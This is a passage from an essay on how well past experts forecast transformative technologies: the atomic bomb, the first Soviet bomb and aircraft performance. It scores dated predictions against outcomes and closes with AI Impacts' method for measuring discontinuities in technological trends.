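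Less than four years later, Fermi ran the first chain reaction. Whether his ten percent estimate was a mistake depends on what he could have known. By early February, nobody had measured whether fission released neutrons. In March and April, teams in Paris and New York reported between 2 and 3.5 neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). Fermi then took Szilard's request more seriously and for a time agreed to delay publication.

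He was still not convinced. He spent the summer of 1939 studying cosmic rays in Michigan, while Szilard wrote to him about plans for a large experiment with uranium and graphite. By May 1941 he gave that method an even chance. His odds had risen from 1 to 9 to even, which means he treated the results of those two years as nine times likelier if a chain reaction was possible than if it was not. The shift was probably larger, since the later estimate covered only graphite and the earlier one covered any method.

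Fermi's record looks like that of a careful man learning from data, but a single case can't show that he was well calibrated. A commenter on Aird's essay objected that the exact percentage doesn't matter, because if the physicist best placed to judge thought in 1939 that a chain reaction probably would not happen, he lacked most of the information he needed, and so would any expert in his position. That is true, and ten percent was a fair way for Fermi to express it, but "remote possibility" was a poor one because most listeners would take it to mean a chance small enough to ignore. As Rabi pointed out in his reply, whether a chance is small enough to ignore also depends on the stakes.

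### From tons to kilograms

A chain reaction is not enough to make a bomb, and in 1939 most physicists who considered a bomb thought it impractical. According to *The atomic bomb* (2026), a weapon was then thought to need several tons of natural uranium. Szilard wrote in March that a bomb would probably be too heavy for an aeroplane, though a boat might carry it. The letter Einstein signed for President Roosevelt in August repeated the point.

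Bohr had suggested in February that slow neutrons split only the rare isotope uranium-235. In April he discussed a bomb with colleagues at Princeton and concluded that separating enough uranium-235 was out of the question because "it would take the entire efforts of a country". He was roughly right about the effort required but wrongly assumed that no country would make it.

Nobody, including Bohr, had yet worked out how much uranium-235 a bomb would need. In the spring of 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, both refugees at the University of Birmingham, calculated that a few kilograms would be enough if the uranium-235 was pure and the reaction used fast neutrons. Peierls had published a paper on critical mass the year before, after concluding that ordinary uranium would not explode and that nobody was likely to separate the isotopes. A bomb needing only a few kilograms would fit in an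 aircraft, so the obstacle was now building a factory that could produce that much of a substance so far available only in traces.

The two men set this out in a memorandum that also proposed how to bring the parts of a bomb together. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Frisch-Peierls Memorandum*, they thought the weapon would be practically irresistible, and that the spread of radioactive material would kill so many civilians that Britain might not want to use it. They also thought Germany might already be building one, since all the theory they had used was in print.

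Their figure was a rough one, and later estimates show how rough. In November 1941 an American committee published a range, in a secret report, of 2 to 100 kilograms. Its calculation began with the radius of a sphere of critical mass:

R = k × √(l_t × l_f)

Here l_t is the average distance a neutron travels between collisions, l_f is the average distance it travels before causing a fission, and k is a number that depends on how many neutrons each fission releases. The committee used k = 1.73 and knew that l_t was 2 or 3 centimetres. But nobody had enough pure uranium-235 to measure l_f for fast neutrons, and indirect experiments were consistent with either 7 or 42 centimetres. An l_f of 7 centimetres gave a radius of 7 centimetres and a mass of 26 kilograms, while an l_f of 42 centimetres gave a radius of 21 centimetres and a mass of 720 kilograms. Surrounding the uranium with material that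 bounces escaping neutrons back would halve the radius and so cut the mass to an eighth, which is roughly 3 kilograms in the first case and 90 in the second.

A sixfold uncertainty in one measurement thus became a nearly thirtyfold uncertainty in the critical mass. The accepted value for a bare sphere is now about 50 kilograms. Frisch and Peierls's estimate was much too low, but their conclusion still held because a bomber could easily carry 50 kilograms.

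### The committees of 1941

Three reports from 1941 contain forecasts precise enough to score. On 17 May a committee of the National Academy of Sciences, chaired by the Chicago physicist Arthur Compton, advised the American government on whether fission deserved more money. The committee put the chances of a chain reaction at "better than even" and thought that, with enough support, it might come within 18 months. Fermi's pile of uranium and graphite at the University of Chicago achieved the reaction on 2 December 1942, two weeks after the 18 months ended.

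The committee was less accurate about which method would work, though its members rightly hoped that one of several would. A pile needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons so that they split uranium-235 before uranium-238 can absorb them. The committee considered graphite less promising than beryllium or heavy water (water made with a heavier form of hydrogen) and recommended it mainly because it was available, but graphite worked.

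Their optimistic estimate for separating enough uranium-235 for bombs was three to five years. They noted that a chain reaction might produce another usable element, later named plutonium, within a year of starting. Allowing for development, they wrote that "atomic bombs can hardly be anticipated before 1945". They expected the first military use of fission to be radioactive material scattered from aircraft, but nobody used this method in the war.

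British scientists were more confident. The MAUD Committee (1941), which the government had set up after the Frisch-Peierls memorandum, reported in July that it had begun "with more skepticism than belief" but now thought a bomb containing about 25 pounds (11 kilograms) of uranium-235 was practicable. It estimated that a plant costing about £5 million would make a kilogram a day, enough for three bombs a month. Imperial Chemical Industries, Britain's largest chemical company, estimated that the material for a first bomb could be ready by the end of 1943, assuming "no major difficulty of an entirely unforeseen character". The United States exploded its first bomb about 18 months after that date.

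Vannevar Bush, who directed American military research, received a draft of the MAUD report that month. It impressed him because respected scientists had drawn up actual plans, and he asked Compton's committee to check the bomb's critical mass and destructive power (Department of Energy, *The MAUD Report*). The enlarged committee reported on 6 November that it now expected bombs "in significant quantity within three or four years", or between November 1944 and November 1945, if the country spared no effort (National Academy of Sciences, 1941). It estimated that the separation plant would cost $50 million to $100 million and that other costs would be about $30 million.

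| Date | Forecaster | Event | Forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 1933 | Rutherford | Power from atoms | "Moonshine" | Chain reaction in December 1942 | Right about accelerators, wrong if he meant any method |
| Early 1939 | Fermi | Chain reaction | 10% | It happened | One case can't show |
| April 1939 | Bohr | Bomb | Not practical, as it needs a whole country's effort | First bomb in July 1945 | Wrong about the bomb, close on the effort |
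| Spring 1940 | Frisch and Peierls | Critical mass of uranium-235 | A few kilograms | About 50 kg for a bare sphere | Roughly ten times too low |
| May 1941 | Academy committee | Chain reaction | Better than even, perhaps within 18 months | 2 December 1942 | Two weeks |
| May 1941 | Academy committee | Bomb | Hardly before 1945 | July 1945 | None |
| July 1941 | MAUD Committee | Material for a first bomb | End of 1943 | Mid-1945 | About 18 months too early |
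| July 1941 | MAUD Committee | Cost of one separation plant | £5 million (about $20 million) | About $2 billion for the whole project | About 100 times, though the two sums cover different things |
| November 1941 | Academy committee | Bombs in quantity | November 1944 to November 1945 | Three bombs exploded in July and August 1945 | None, if three is a quantity |
| November 1941 | Academy committee | Plant and other costs | $80–130 million | About $2 billion | 15 to 25 times too low |

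The committee's forecast of a "significant quantity" was right only on a generous reading. It estimated that destroying Germany's military and industrial targets would take between one and ten tons of uranium-235, and three bombs were very few by that standard. The committee also badly underestimated the effect of each bomb. So did the British, who expected a force of 1,800 tons of TNT, about an eighth of the Hiroshima bomb's.

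The British figure covers a single plant that separates uranium by one method, whereas the $2 billion that Badash and colleagues give as the final cost covers the entire American project, including several ways of separating uranium, the reactors that made plutonium and the design of the bombs. An appendix to the November report offers a fairer comparison. In it, American engineers estimated that a plant of the British design, with the same output of a kilogram a day, would cost $50 million, two and a half times the British figure. No one had yet built such a plant. The November report's total is closer in scope to the final cost because it was meant to include everything, but it was at least 15 times too low.

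Delay in deciding also explains part of MAUD's 18-month error. The committee had warned that any considerable delay would push the date back by the same amount. When the Australian physicist Mark Oliphant flew to the United States in late August to ask why nobody had responded, he learned that Lyman Briggs, who ran the American uranium committee, had locked the British papers in his safe without showing them to the committee's members. Oliphant told the members that a bomb would cost $25 million and that Britain had neither the money nor the people.

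### What set the pace

Time and money went mainly into the explosive material. The November committee expected separation to be the slowest and most expensive part of the work, and its appendix shows why. In the method that MAUD recommended, gaseous diffusion, pumps force a gas containing uranium through barriers full of tiny holes. Molecules with uranium-235 are slightly lighter and pass through slightly faster, so the gas on the far side contains a little more of it. The plant repeats this in stages, and the number of stages is

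n = ln G / (α − 1)

where α is the factor by which one stage raises the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238, and G is the factor by which the whole plant must raise it. The committee assumed that a working stage would achieve α = 1.00207. Going from waste with half the natural proportion of uranium-235 to nearly pure product takes G = 27,800. The natural logarithm of G is 10.23, so n is about 4,950.

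Each of those stages needed pumps, seals and lubricants that the corrosive gas would not destroy. The American version of the plant would draw 72,000 kilowatts to make a kilogram a day, and the committee thought it very unlikely that anyone could have a plant ready in under two years. The gun that would assemble the bomb looked easy by comparison. A British expert estimated that it would take one or two months to work out how to reach the necessary speed.

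Nobody knew in 1941 which method would work at full scale. The academy's appendix therefore recommended "parallel development", in which engineers would pursue every promising way of separating uranium at once and start designing factories before the laboratory work was finished. MAUD, the most influential feasibility study, had chosen gaseous diffusion and dismissed the centrifuge, the electromagnetic method and plutonium. The Americans built separation plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, which supplied the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb, and reactors at Hanford in Washington State, which supplied the plutonium for the Trinity test, the first atomic explosion, and for the Nagasaki bomb.

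Plutonium was also delayed. The May committee had thought it might yield bombs within twelve months of the first chain reaction, not counting time for development, but it took 31 months. The uranium and plutonium routes produced usable weapons within weeks of each other, and an administrator who had funded only one could not have known in advance that it would succeed.

All this required more money than anyone would have approved in 1939. Badash and colleagues remark that history might have been different if anyone had foreseen the final cost. The scientists did have an argument for spending large sums. George Kistiakowsky, a chemist who wrote the November report's appendix on explosive effects, took one uranium bomb as equal to 4,000 tons of TNT. Delivering that much TNT would take 1,000 bomber flights, and he put the cost of each at $50,000, including crews, airfields and lost aircraft.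 By this estimate one bomb was worth $50 million, so a plant costing $100 million would pay for itself with its second bomb.

### Who knew before Hiroshima

The idea of an atomic bomb was public knowledge in 1939. Science News Letter connected fission with explosives that February. In May William Laurence of the New York Times wrote that a tiny amount of uranium-235 could blow a hole 100 miles across, which was a wild exaggeration. In June the German physicist Siegfried Flügge published a calculation that a large enough mass of uranium would react in less than a ten-thousandth of a second. Badash and colleagues conclude that any literate person that year could have known such weapons were conceivable.

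Szilard's first attempt to persuade physicists not to publish failed in the spring of 1939, when Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published its neutron measurements anyway. The war changed attitudes, and by mid-1940 American scientists were withholding their results. From then on, outsiders knew only what had been known in about 1940, when many nuclear physicists still assumed that if anyone built a bomb, it would be the next generation.

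Aird notes that even Harry Truman learned of the project only when he became president, and that most of the people working on it did not know its purpose. But he argues that the surprise was less widespread than later writers suggest. Britain, Germany and the Soviet Union all had their own programmes, and Soviet leaders knew of the American one. The Department of Energy thinks that British discussions of the MAUD report probably first alerted Soviet intelligence. Aird found no clear evidence of whether physicists and officials outside these programmes thought a bomb was decades away, though he did not claim to have searched hard.

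Experts who did not know how far the American project had got could still be surprised by the bomb. In August 1945 British intelligence was holding the chief German nuclear scientists at Farm Hall, a country house in England, and secretly recording them. Werner Heisenberg, one of the founders of quantum mechanics, who had worked on uranium during the war, was among them. Physics World describes his reaction to the BBC's report of Hiroshima as incredulous. The German army had opened an office for nuclear research by the summer of 1939, before any other power, so he had known of the possibility for as long as anyone, but he did not know how much progress the Americans had made.

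The public silence during the war was therefore a bad guide to progress, as the newspapers' silence about the Wrights had been, though this time outsiders could not have gone to see for themselves. Aird doubts how far the case applies to AI, because he considered AI development much more open than the bomb's.

### Why the forecasts improved

Before fission was discovered, neither Rutherford's experience nor Szilard's imagination was enough to predict when atomic energy would arrive. Physicists had spent four decades watching nuclei give off small particles and had reasonably concluded that nuclei never broke into large pieces. Once fission was known, opinions changed quickly. At Berkeley, J. Robert Oppenheimer, who later directed the Los Alamos laboratory, first told a colleague that fission was impossible and offered a proof. Within hours he had seen its traces on an oscilloscope. Minutes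 later he suggested that it should release neutrons, and he was soon talking about bombs.

Forecasters could now ask the people running each experiment how long they needed, as the May 1941 committee did. It gave dates and costs for separate experiments with graphite, beryllium and heavy water, and reached its estimate of 18 months by adding up the time needed for work already under way.

Knowing the physics was not enough to predict the bomb, though. In April 1939 Bohr understood fission as well as anyone, and he still dismissed the bomb. He had no figure for the critical mass and no design for a plant, and he was guessing at what a government would spend. By late 1941 the committees had a rough figure for the critical mass and a rough plant design, and the war was about to show how much a government would spend.

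The forecasters also helped bring about the result. Fermi, whose even odds the committee quoted in May, went on to build the pile. The November estimate assumed that the country would make "all possible effort", and its readers were the officials who could order that effort. A forecast of this kind is partly a plan, and people can make a plan come true by spending more on it. The errors in the schedule were small partly because the American government eventually spent at least 15 times what the committee had expected, much of it on parallel plants that guarded against the failure of any one method. If Congress had held the project to $130 million, the bomb would almost certainly have missed the dates in the report.

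The good record of 1941 also rests on very few forecasts, and they were not independent. Compton chaired both American committees, and the second was partly meant to verify the British work. The forecasters admitted that luck could shift the dates, and in May they thought delay more likely than early success. The forecasts show only that people close to the work, who knew the physics and had a list of the remaining steps, judged the length of a four-year project to within about a year and a half, but could not judge its cost to within a factor of ten.

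## American estimates of the first Soviet bomb

After August 1945 American officials had to forecast when the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb. This looked easier than the task of the 1941 committees, which had to forecast a weapon that might never work. The officials knew that the bomb worked and how to make it, and they had only one serious rival to watch. For these reasons the historian Gordin, in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, considers the Soviet bomb a much easier forecast than the arrival of AGI. Most of the forecasters were still wrong by years. The Soviet Union exploded its first bomb on 29 August 1949, at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, when the CIA thought the most probable date was nearly four years away.

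Any estimate combined a judgment of how hard it is to make a bomb with a judgment of how capable the Soviets were. To judge the difficulty, forecasters had two cases to go on: the Americans had succeeded in about three and a half years, and the Germans had failed.

### From two years to never

General Leslie Groves ran the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme. Within three months of 1945, he gave three different estimates of how long another country would need to build a bomb. In September he told the War Department that the Soviets would need three years for the science and five for the industrial problems if they made a major effort, or seven to ten years at a peacetime pace. In October he told the House of Representatives that another country would need 5 to 20 years. In November he told the Senate that the Soviets would need 15 to 20 years if they worked in complete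 secrecy, and more likely 20. In 1946, Time's *Science* reported his estimate as "20 to 60 years".

Groves had a low opinion of Soviet engineers, and American industrialists encouraged it. Houghton (2014), in *(W)Archives*, describes what they told him in May and June 1945. An official of DuPont, which had built the plutonium plant at Hanford, said the Soviets would not live long enough to build one. DuPont's president, Walter Carpenter, thought they would need at least four or five years if they already had the basic plans. The president of Westinghouse estimated at least three years for a working electromagnetic separation plant if the Soviets used captured German scientists. A vice president of Union Carbide estimated at least ten years for gaseous diffusion.

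A country needs only one of these plants to make its first bomb, so the plant that took the least time mattered most. Carpenter's estimate of four or five years, counted from June 1945, put the first Soviet bomb between June 1949 and June 1950, close to the actual date. Groves grew more confident in his own, longer estimate. In June 1948 he wrote in the Saturday Evening Post that the Soviets could not build a bomb within a decade even if they had received the complete American blueprints in 1945. The drawings for the Oak Ridge plants alone would have weighed more than 230 tons.

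Many physicists expected the bomb much sooner. Fleming's *The Cold War & Its Origins, 1917–1960* quotes a statement from late summer 1945 in which the atomic scientists at Chicago estimated that other nations would need two to five years, because no fundamental secrets remained. That December the chemist Harrison Brown called three years a reasonable estimate and probably an upper limit. Irving Langmuir of General Electric, who had visited the Soviet Union in 1945, wrote in early 1946 that the Soviets would begin making bombs within about three years. After the Soviet test, the Federation of American Scientists' *F.A.S. Newsletter* (1949) recommended rereading his chapter.

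Leo Szilard told Congress that the Soviet Union would need six years to build a bomb. Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz compared several countries by their incentives, scientists, technology, starting point and access to uranium, and estimated five years. Gordin points out that many of the project's scientists had met leading Soviet physicists before the war and thought them as able as their own colleagues. The Chicago scientists were also arguing against a policy of secrecy, and a short estimate helped their case.

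Other scientists sided with Groves. Arthur Compton, who had chaired the academy's committees in 1941, said in 1948 that the Soviets would need at least four more years and that he would not be surprised if they had no bomb before 1970. J. Robert Oppenheimer wrote that year that they would not succeed "for a long time to come". According to Houghton, President Truman thought the Soviets would never build a bomb.

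Gordin finds that people with more access to secrets tended to give longer estimates. One secret that supported a longer estimate was that Groves had organised an Anglo-American trust that controlled 97% of the world's known uranium. Few people outside the government knew of the trust.

Institutional interest may also have influenced the estimates. Gordin writes that the Air Force, which would deliver American bombs, favoured a short timeline, while the Navy, which feared becoming obsolete, favoured a long one. He gives no dates for either timeline, and the official record shows no such split. Air Force intelligence agreed with the CIA's July 1948 estimate. In July 1949 the Air Force's intelligence directorate issued an inter-agency assessment with the same conclusion (declassified documents in Burr 2009).

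| Made | Forecaster | Forecast | Error against 29 August 1949 |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1945 | Chicago scientists | 1947 to 1950 | None, though the range is wide |
| October 1945 | Szilard | October 1951 | 2 years too late |
| November 1945 | Groves | 1960 to 1965 | 11 to 16 years too late |
| December 1945 | Brown | By December 1948 | 8 months too early |
| Early 1946 | Langmuir | Early 1949 | About half a year too early |
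| 1946 | Bethe and Seitz | About 1951 | About 2 years too late |
| May 1948 | Compton | 1952 at the earliest | At least 2½ years too late |
| July 1948 | British Joint Intelligence Committee | January 1951 | 16 months too late |
| July 1948 | CIA, earliest date | Mid-1950 | 10 months too late |
| July 1948 | CIA, most probable date | Mid-1953 | 3 years and 10 months too late |

Guesses ranged from two years to never, so some were bound to come close, and Langmuir's success alone doesn't show that he had a better method. The American estimates made in 1948 were mostly worse than those of 1945 and 1946, even though the forecasters had more evidence and less time left to predict.

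### The CIA's dates

The CIA's Office of Reports and Estimates (ORE) was responsible for the government's best judgment of when the Soviets would have an atomic bomb. Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, writes that its projections became "more precise but less accurate". In October 1946, ORE expected a bomb between 1950 and 1953. In December 1947, it doubted that the Soviets could have one before 1953 and was almost certain they could not before 1951.

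The best-known estimate is the CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, a memorandum to Truman dated 6 July 1948. It gave mid-1950 as the earliest "remotely possible" date for a Soviet bomb and mid-1953 as the most probable. The most probable date was five years away, more than four times the actual wait of under 14 months. The CIA repeated the mid-1953 estimate on 24 August 1949, five days before the first Soviet test.

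Gordin notes that both dates fit the popular round estimate of five years. Mid-1950 was about five years after the first American bombs, and mid-1953 was five years after the memorandum. People who said "five years" in 1945 often said the same in 1947 and 1949. Many never specified whether they meant a working reactor, a first test or a stockpile, so they could keep repeating the number without noticing that the date they were predicting had moved later.

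The analysts warned readers that their estimates were uncertain. In 1946 they called any ten-year projection of Soviet production "at best educated guesswork". In 1948 the CIA told Truman that it was still impossible to determine the project's exact status, and that it had to rely on American, British and Canadian experience. These warnings were honest, but analysts who know so little should give a wide range, and the CIA's estimate left almost no room for a bomb before mid-1950.

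### Where the error came from

In a report of 1 June 1947, ORE analysts used the pace of the American programme to estimate the earliest date for a Soviet bomb. They believed that the Soviets had at most a small pilot reactor like the one Enrico Fermi had started in Chicago in December 1942. The Americans had taken 31½ months to get from that reactor to the Trinity test. Adding 31½ months to June 1947 gives January 1950, which the analysts called "the absolute lower limit".

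The Soviet test came 27 months after the report. Either the Soviets covered the remaining distance faster than the Americans had, or they were already further along in June 1947. Henry Lowenhaupt, a CIA analyst who worked on the problem at the time, supports the second explanation. He writes in *On the Soviet Nuclear Scent* that the test showed Soviet plutonium production was much further along than the agency had suspected. Using the American timeline was reasonable, but the analysts dated the Soviet start too late and then assumed the Soviets couldn't go faster than the Americans had.

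The American estimates put the most probable date years after that limit, mainly because of uranium. American ore could contain 50% uranium or more, while Soviet ore often contained 1 or 2%. Western governments had bought up the foreign supply and restricted exports of equipment. The shortage was a reasonable basis for a forecast in 1946, and Gordin agrees that it significantly slowed the Soviet project.

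It became much less reasonable in early 1947, when an engineer at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the works was sending 30 tons of very pure calcium a month to the Soviet Union. The United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. Chemists can use such calcium to extract uranium metal from its oxide, and Steury says nobody had a non-nuclear use for so much of it. Shipping papers showed three rail cars of it going to Elektrostal, near Moscow, where German specialists were making uranium metal.

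Thirty tons of calcium a month was enough to produce 60 tons of uranium. The analysts estimated that the Soviets had 514 tons of uranium oxide in hand and 2,200 tons of uranium in reserves. At 60 tons a month, the oxide would last about seven months and the reserves another three years. The analysts saw that the calcium and ore figures conflicted, and concluded that the ore could not support such a large project. They could equally have concluded that their ore figures, which came from pre-war geological surveys, were too low. The figures were in fact too low, and the Soviets were already mining deposits in the Urals that the analysts had no direct evidence of.

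The calcium evidence was recent and detailed, and wartime aerial photographs of the works supported it, but it did not prove that the Soviets had the ore, since a government can order supplies for a plant before it has ore to process there. Willard Machle, the CIA's head of scientific intelligence, complained after the test that the agency had relied entirely on geological reasoning. Lowenhaupt blamed hubris. Steury suggests that the analysts, mostly physicists and engineers, were used to hard data and distrusted reports from agents. He also finds that none of ORE's roughly 80 formal estimates between 1946 and 1949 dealt solely with the Soviet bomb.

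By July 1949 the CIA and other agencies had better figures, but their estimate was still too late. In a covering note, R. Gordon Arneson of the State Department explained that over 80% of the Soviets' uranium now came from abroad, mostly from Saxony and Czechoslovakia, and that heavy water was the limiting factor for a first bomb. If the Soviets used only reactors moderated by heavy water, they could not make enough plutonium before mid-1951. The agencies kept mid-1950 as the earliest date for a bomb because the Soviets seemed to have finished a plant for extracting plutonium.

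Reactors can also use graphite, as Fermi's had. Arneson wrote that the agencies had not heard even "low grade rumors" of suitable Soviet graphite, though he warned that they could not rule it out. According to the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*, Igor Kurchatov, the head of the Soviet programme, had told Stalin in 1946 that he had chosen graphite for speed. The lack of rumours was weak evidence because, by March 1948, CIA field reports said that no useful scientific information of any kind was leaving the Soviet Union, so the agencies would probably have heard nothing either way. Arneson added that military planners wanted estimates that erred on the safe side and therefore assumed fairly quick Soviet progress, but even the cautious date was ten months too late.

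Groves's assumption about industry was partly right. Gordin thinks the obstacles Groves named, such as the uranium shortage and the ruined factories, delayed the Soviets most. But Groves assumed a Soviet economy operating under normal conditions, and Stalin was willing to strip Eastern Europe of machinery and let civilians endure shortages. Groves should have given this possibility more weight, because his own estimate of September 1945 had distinguished a major effort from a peacetime pace.

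Espionage was harder to allow for. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the British team that worked on the bomb, had passed its secrets to the Soviets, but the British arrested him only in early 1950. Burr estimates that spying saved the Soviets a year or two, while Fleming thought it saved a few months at most. Even two years would explain only about half of the CIA's error. The analysts could not have known about Fuchs before his arrest, but a British court had convicted another atomic scientist, Alan Nunn May, in 1946. After that, they had little reason to assume, as ORE still did in July 1950, that the Soviets had gained nothing from spying on the Manhattan Project.

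### Detection, and the director's defence

The Air Force discovered the test because it had started looking long before the CIA expected one. According to Lowenhaupt, early intelligence about the German scientists encouraged this search. By the spring of 1949, aircraft were routinely collecting particles from the air. On 3 September, a weather plane carrying special filters flew from Japan to Alaska, and technicians found radioactive traces on the filters. The system had raised 111 earlier alarms, all with natural causes such as earthquakes, but this time laboratories found debris from a plutonium bomb.

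ORE's analysts seem to have known little of this. On 20 September, three days before Truman announced the Soviet explosion, they issued another paper that gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb.

On 17 October Roscoe Hillenkoetter, the CIA's director, told Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy that he did not think "we were taken by surprise", since the error was only a few months. He was measuring from mid-1950, which his own memorandum had described as remotely possible. The chairman, Brien McMahon, read out the date of mid-1953, and Senator Eugene Millikin called it a "very bad mis-estimate". Representative Chet Holifield defended the agency by saying that nobody can order intelligence from Russia like groceries. The lack of intelligence is a fair excuse for not knowing the date, but it was also a reason to widen the range, which the analysts had narrowed.

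### The advantage of going second

Steury thinks the analysts failed to allow for the Soviets' "incalculable advantage" of knowing for certain that a bomb would work. The Americans had hedged by building plants for several methods at once, but after 1945 anyone could learn from their official history, the Smyth Report, that reactors could make plutonium for a bomb. The Soviets also worked on other methods, including gaseous diffusion, but they did not have to wait for those before testing a plutonium bomb.

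Even with this advantage, the Soviets took four years from Hiroshima, while the Manhattan Project took about three and a half. Gordin notes that no country has yet beaten the American time, but the Soviets came close despite poorer ore and a devastated economy. Nobody can say how much it helped them to know that the bomb worked, because they also had spies, German specialists and Stalin's coercion.

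Groves missed the advantage of going second even though he had built the first bomb. He judged the Soviet task by the size of his own, down to the weight of the drawings, but much of his project's effort had gone into finding out what would work. The Chicago scientists, who had worked on the same project, saw that a successor could skip much of that search. Both Groves and the scientists knew the American programme from the inside, but not the Soviet one. Gordin sees a similar problem in AI, where companies rather than governments now keep the secrets. An engineer at a leading company may know exactly how hard a system was to build and still overestimate how long a rival will need to build its own.

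## How fast aircraft and explosives improved

Simon Newcomb, General Groves and the CIA's analysts all made their forecasts by thinking about obstacles. A forecaster can instead measure how fast a technology has been improving and assume the trend will continue. This method would have predicted aircraft speeds fairly well for decades, but it would have missed the atomic bomb, because nothing in the record of earlier explosives pointed to one.

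### From 852 feet to the B-29

Wilbur Wright's best flight at Kitty Hawk covered 852 feet in 59 seconds. In October 1905 he flew 24 miles, about 150 times as far. In June 1919 two British airmen, John Alcock and Arthur Brown, flew a modified bomber nonstop across the Atlantic. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) puts the range needed for the crossing at about 1,600 miles. The flight took around 16 hours, at roughly four times the speed of the best passenger liner.

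On 26 April 1939 the German test pilot Fritz Wendel flew a Messerschmitt built for record attempts at 469 miles per hour, and nobody flew a piston-engined aircraft faster for thirty years. On 1 August that year an Italian crew flew 8,038 miles round a closed circuit.

The B-29, the four-engined American bomber that carried the atomic bombs to Japan, gave up speed for range and load. Its top speed was around 350 miles per hour, well short of Wendel's record. The B-29 that bombed Hiroshima carried a 9,700-pound bomb more than 1,500 miles and flew back. In November 1945, another crew loaded a B-29 with fuel instead of bombs and flew it 7,916 miles nonstop from Guam to Washington.

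The rate of progress depends on what is measured. The doubling times below assume steady growth between the two dates. The Flyer's airspeed and engine weight are from the National Park Service's *The Wright Flyer*. Its load, mostly the pilot, is the difference between the loaded and empty weights (750 and 605 pounds) in the Museum of Flight's *Wright 1903 Flyer Replica*.

| Measure | Start | End | Increase | Doubling time |
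|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed through the air | 31 mph, December 1903 | 469 mph, April 1939 | 15 times | 9.0 years |
| Longest flight | 852 feet, December 1903 | 8,038 miles, August 1939 | 50,000 times | 2.3 years |
| Load | 145 lb, December 1903 | 9,700 lb, August 1945 | 67 times | 6.9 years |
| Load × distance | 23 pound-miles, December 1903 | 14.6 million pound-miles, August 1945 | 620,000 times | 2.2 years |
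| Engine power per pound of engine | 0.07 hp, December 1903 | 0.9 hp, June 1940 | 13 times | 9.9 years |

The first figure is slightly sensitive to the Flyer's airspeed. At 34 miles per hour instead of 31, the doubling time is 9.3 years.

The average doesn't show how sharply growth in the distance record slowed. Nearly half of the 15.6 doublings came before the end of 1905, when the Wrights were doubling their longest flight every three months. From then until the Atlantic crossing in 1919, the record doubled about every 2.3 years. Between 1919 and 1939 it rose at most fivefold, so each doubling took at least 8.6 years. A forecaster in 1919 who extended the average growth since Kitty Hawk would have predicted a non-stop flight of about 250 million miles by 1939.

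Speed records rose more steadily, by an average of 16 miles per hour a year until the mid-1950s, according to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records*. A straight line would have predicted them well over that period, unlike an exponential curve fitted to the early years.

### What drove the gains

Speed doubled slowly because air resistance makes each doubling so expensive. The power needed to fly level at high speed is roughly

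P = ½ρV³ × f

where ρ is the density of the air, V the speed, and f the "drag area", roughly the size of a flat plate that would have the same drag as the aircraft if someone held it square to the wind. It follows, as Loftin (1985), in *Quest for Performance*, a history published by NASA, points out, that top speed grows only as the cube root of power divided by drag area. Doubling the speed takes eight times as much power for each square foot of drag area. Wendel flew 15 times as fast as the Flyer, which by this rule took about 3,500 times as much. Measured that way, aircraft improved at a rate that doubled their performance every three years, even though their speed doubled only every nine.

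Designers made aircraft faster by reducing drag and improving engines. The Fokker E-III, a German fighter of the First World War, had a drag area of 12.61 square feet. The P-51 Mustang, a much larger American fighter of the Second World War, had a drag area of 3.57 square feet. At the same power, that reduction alone would make an aircraft 52% faster. Most of the remaining gain came from engines. The Wrights' engine weighed 14 pounds per horsepower, and by 1940 aircraft engines weighed about 1.1 pounds.

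Much of the reduction in drag came from metal airframes. In the 1920s and 1930s builders replaced wood, cloth and wire with metal skins that carried part of the load, which let them remove the second wing and most of the outside struts and retract the wheels in flight. These changes worked best together. Loftin describes aircraft history as a series of plateaus, on which designers refined one type of aircraft for years before somebody combined several new techniques in a much better one. His example of such a combination is the Douglas DC-3, a 1930s airliner.

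It is harder to say how much of this improvement was due to war spending. The First World War clearly sped up aircraft development. According to Loftin, in 1914 most intelligent people who thought about flying at all saw it as a curiosity, like tightrope walking, and designers had not settled on any standard type of aircraft. By November 1918 the warring countries had specialised aircraft for fighting, bombing and working with armies.

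However, the Second World War doesn't seem to have made propeller aircraft improve faster. The blog Nintil used Loftin's charts to check whether progress sped up once governments were spending heavily on these aircraft, and found that speed, drag and the other measures stayed on their pre-war trends. Loftin calls the years from 1926 to 1939 a "design revolution" and the war years a time of refinement. The charts start in 1920, so they can't show how the First World War affected progress. They also leave out the number of aircraft built, though much of the money went into production.

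Jet engines are a possible exception. Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain had engines running by 1937. According to Nintil, the war probably hastened their development, though there was too little pre-war progress to compare it with. In June 1940 a committee of the American National Academy of Sciences judged that a gas turbine, the core of a jet engine, could hardly be a feasible engine for aeroplanes. The committee thought that matching the 1.1 pounds per horsepower of piston engines was "beyond the realm of possibility with existing materials". Later turbines that drove propellers weighed between a third and a half of a pound per horsepower. The committee was right about the weight of existing engines and the need to match it, but it underestimated how far engineers could improve a machine that was already running in two countries.

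### Counting a jump in years

AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop, looked for past cases in which a technology suddenly got far ahead of its trend. It calls such a jump a discontinuity and measures it in years of earlier progress. The procedure, set out in AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, starts with the last record before the jump, x₀, and the new one, x₁, which comes t years later. If the old trend was a straight line with a gain of r a year, the size of the jump is

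J = (x₁ − x₀)/r − t

Suppose the last record was 600, set five years ago, and the trend had been rising by 2 a year. A new record of 800 is a gain of 200, or 100 years of progress at the old rate. Five years have passed, so the jump is 95 years. If the old trend was exponential with a doubling time of T, the formula becomes

J = T × log₂(x₁/x₀) − t

where the logarithm is simply the number of doublings between the two records.

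Subtracting t keeps catch-up progress from counting as a jump. If nobody improves on a record for a century and then someone makes a century's expected progress at once, the jump is zero. The group records jumps of more than ten years and calls those of more than a hundred "large". It calls a jump "robust" if a researcher judges that the earlier trend was clear enough for the new record to be a real departure from it.

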